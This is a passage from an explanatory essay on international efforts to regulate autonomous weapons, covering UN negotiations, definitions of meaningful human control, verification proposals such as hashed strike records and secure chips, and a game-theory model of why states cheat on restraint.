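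Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts now have an agreed text to build on, but any member can still block the result in 2028.

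Countries that want a treaty could instead use the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against, according to Human Rights Watch. A year later, 166 voted for a second, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an agreement. These resolutions aren't binding, but they show that supporters could probably conclude a treaty among themselves. It would not cover the states with the most advanced weapons unless they joined.

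### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most treaty proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the others. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the UN's group of experts (the GGE on LAWS), would forbid weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, including those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It would allow other autonomous weapons under certain conditions. For example, users should restrict the types of target, the area, the length of the mission and the number of attacks, and should be able to switch the weapon off in time. The weapon should also be unable to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement.

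The first tier of that draft would mostly ban what is already illegal. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants the ban to also cover autonomous weapons that target people. It would prohibit a drone that searches a battlefield for anyone carrying a rifle, even if the drone recognised rifles perfectly. The draft recommended restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects" but did not ban targeting people outright.

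Defining an autonomous weapon also took a lot of work. The chair of the experts told a meeting on 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, that a weapon is autonomous if soldiers specify only a category of target and the weapon picks the targets within it. It is not autonomous if soldiers choose a particular group of targets, such as one enemy formation. A missile that looks for any tanks in the area would therefore be autonomous, but one fired at a column of ten tanks that an officer has seen would not.

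### What is meaningful human control?

The British charity Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and governments have disagreed about it since. If an army sends 50 drones to destroy artillery in a valley, the strictest reading requires a person to see and approve each target. That requires a working radio or cable link to every drone.

On a looser reading, a commander has control if she knows the valley and sets suitable limits beforehand. She might let the drones attack only artillery, for one hour, and only after checking that the farms have been empty for weeks. On the loosest reading, control can come from testing, training and the chain of command, so a general could let the drones attack across a whole province for a week.

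The United States objects to the word "control" because a person can control a weapon completely without exercising any judgement. An operator who approves every strike by reflex controls each attack, but may make worse decisions than an officer who thinks carefully about where to send an autonomous weapon. This is a good objection to the strictest reading, as the hasty approvals described to *+972 Magazine* illustrate, but it does not justify leaving the standard undefined.

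The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that Britain, Germany and Brazil supported and Israel, Russia and the United States opposed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The September text still requires control and human judgement, but Turkey stated on record that it doesn't think these words create a new legal standard. States have therefore agreed on words they interpret differently. Specific limits on area, time and targets would be more useful in a treaty, because an investigator can tell whether a drone flew outside its area much more easily than whether somebody's control was meaningful.

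### Could inspectors verify the limits?

Earlier arms treaties mostly limited objects that inspectors could count or measure. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test that every expert would accept.

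Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, since many of the ingredients have civilian uses. International inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that member states had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Investigators could show this partly because the chemicals left traces in soil and in victims' bodies, whereas they couldn't tell from an explosion whether a person or a computer chose the target.

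Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated the 1997 treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after talks there failed to produce a ban. The treaty has no permanent inspectors. More than 160 countries joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and between December 2025 and February 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty without the major powers can evidently save many lives, but its members may leave when they feel threatened by a state outside it.

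Autonomy is harder to inspect than mines or chemicals because it may be only a software setting. Inspectors could find that 10,000 drones all wait for an operator's approval, and the army could remove that step with an update the next night. The UN experts partly addressed this problem by defining autonomous weapons by their capabilities, whatever their designers intended, so a drone with target-selection software installed but switched off would still count. But almost any drone with a camera and a good enough computer could become capable after an update, and inspectors might need to read the code to know whether it had. Turkey has already said that the September text should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

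Inspectors would have some physical evidence of violations. Russian drones of the type that hit Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for remote control, so no operator could have approved their final targets. A treaty could require every armed drone to have a working control link. Inspectors could then identify the most obvious violations, but a drone with an antenna can still operate without using it.

Another proposal is to make armies keep records that they can't later alter without detection. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggest recording what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. The army would keep the record secret but immediately give an international body a short digital fingerprint of it, called a hash. If investigators later questioned a strike, the army would hand over the record, and its fingerprint would no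 longer match if the army had altered it. An army could still submit a false record at the start or leave out a strike entirely, but a missing record for a publicly known strike would be suspicious.

Secure chips could help with inspections. Many phones and laptops already contain a chip that can certify which software the device is running without revealing the code. An inspector could use one to check that a drone was running approved software, provided both sides trusted the chip and no second computer was hidden in the drone. These checks would work better for a few hundred large aircraft than for millions of cheap drones that fly once.

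Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for strict limits and governments could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce danger by sharing information. One precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid collisions and threatening manoeuvres. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Countries could agree on how uncrewed ships behave near one another, mark them as autonomous, and keep them out of certain areas. They could also exchange testing standards and accident reports. No country would have to reveal its code, and violations such as entering a forbidden area would be fairly easy to see.

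### Why each state wants its rival to hold back

A state may want to automate its own forces while its rival keeps humans in control. Suppose two states, A and B, each value the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps humans in control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps humans in control | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 2, B: 14 |
| A automates | A: 14, B: 2 | A: 5, B: 5 |

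If B holds back, A gets 14 by automating and 10 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 5 by automating and 2 by holding back. A therefore automates regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 5, when they would each have got 10 if both had held back. The payoff may be lower when both automate because automated forces make accidental escalation more likely.

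A penalty could change this. State A gains 4 by cheating on a state that holds back. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, cheating stops being worthwhile when *pF* is at least 4. The penalty must therefore be at least 8 if the chance of detection is 50%, and at least 40 if it is 10%, which is four times the value of a year of mutual restraint.

No court or police force can impose such a penalty on the United States, China or Russia. The most realistic punishment is that the rival automates too. Suppose the states face this choice every year, and a state caught cheating loses its rival's restraint for good. It then gets 5 a year instead of 10, starting the next year. If each year counts for δ times as much as the one before, that future loss is worth 5δ/(1 − δ) today. Restraint therefore holds if

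*p* × 5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4.

| Value of next year compared with this year (δ) | Future loss if caught | Chance of detection needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 9% |
| 70% | 11.7 | 34% |
| 50% | 5 | 80% |

Quite weak inspections can thus deter a government that cares about the distant future. But a government that expects war next month cares much less about what happens in ten years. No realistic inspection system would catch an overnight software update 80% of the time, so the treaty would be most likely to fail when a war began.

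Fear of retaliation can sometimes deter countries from using a weapon even in wartime. Britain and Germany both stockpiled poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other in battle. However, a country has to detect a violation before it can retaliate, and soldiers who would quickly notice a gas attack might never learn that a drone had chosen its own target. The country also needs to have its own autonomous software ready. A treaty that banned the use of autonomous weapons while allowing research would preserve the threat of retaliation, but it would also make cheating easier.

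False accusations are also a problem. If two honest states each had a 5% chance per year of being wrongly accused, they would have only a 36% chance of going ten years without a false accusation (0.95²⁰). The first response to a suspected violation should therefore be an investigation or a temporary suspension, not the permanent end of the agreement.

The incentive to cheat may be weaker than in this table. If autonomous weapons are unreliable or likely to start unwanted wars, automating alone might be worth only 8 to A, less than the 10 it gets from mutual restraint. Neither state would then want to cheat as long as it trusted the other, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Inspections would only have to reassure each side that the other was complying. A treaty could therefore become easier to reach if there is evidence that these weapons fail in dangerous ways, and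 harder if there is evidence that they win battles.

### What a treaty would leave alone

A treaty based on the current UN texts would not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, because a person formally approves the targets. It could encourage armies to use more of these systems, with officers approving long lists of recommendations to stay within the rules. The December draft recommended measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. It also restated the principle that people remain responsible for what these weapons do, but this does not close the responsibility gap.

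The rules would also do little about policing. The September text covers only the law of war, which does not apply to a police force that uses armed drones against protesters in peacetime. The American directive also binds only the Pentagon, and not the police, border guards or the CIA, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The General Assembly could consider human rights law as well, which is one reason campaigners prefer it. Even a broader weapons treaty would probably leave out mass surveillance, which Anthropic's contract limits covered.

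A treaty would also not determine who commands the machines. A rule that a human must approve every attack does not specify how many humans there must be or whom they answer to, so a president could comply with a few dozen loyal officers who approved whatever he ordered.
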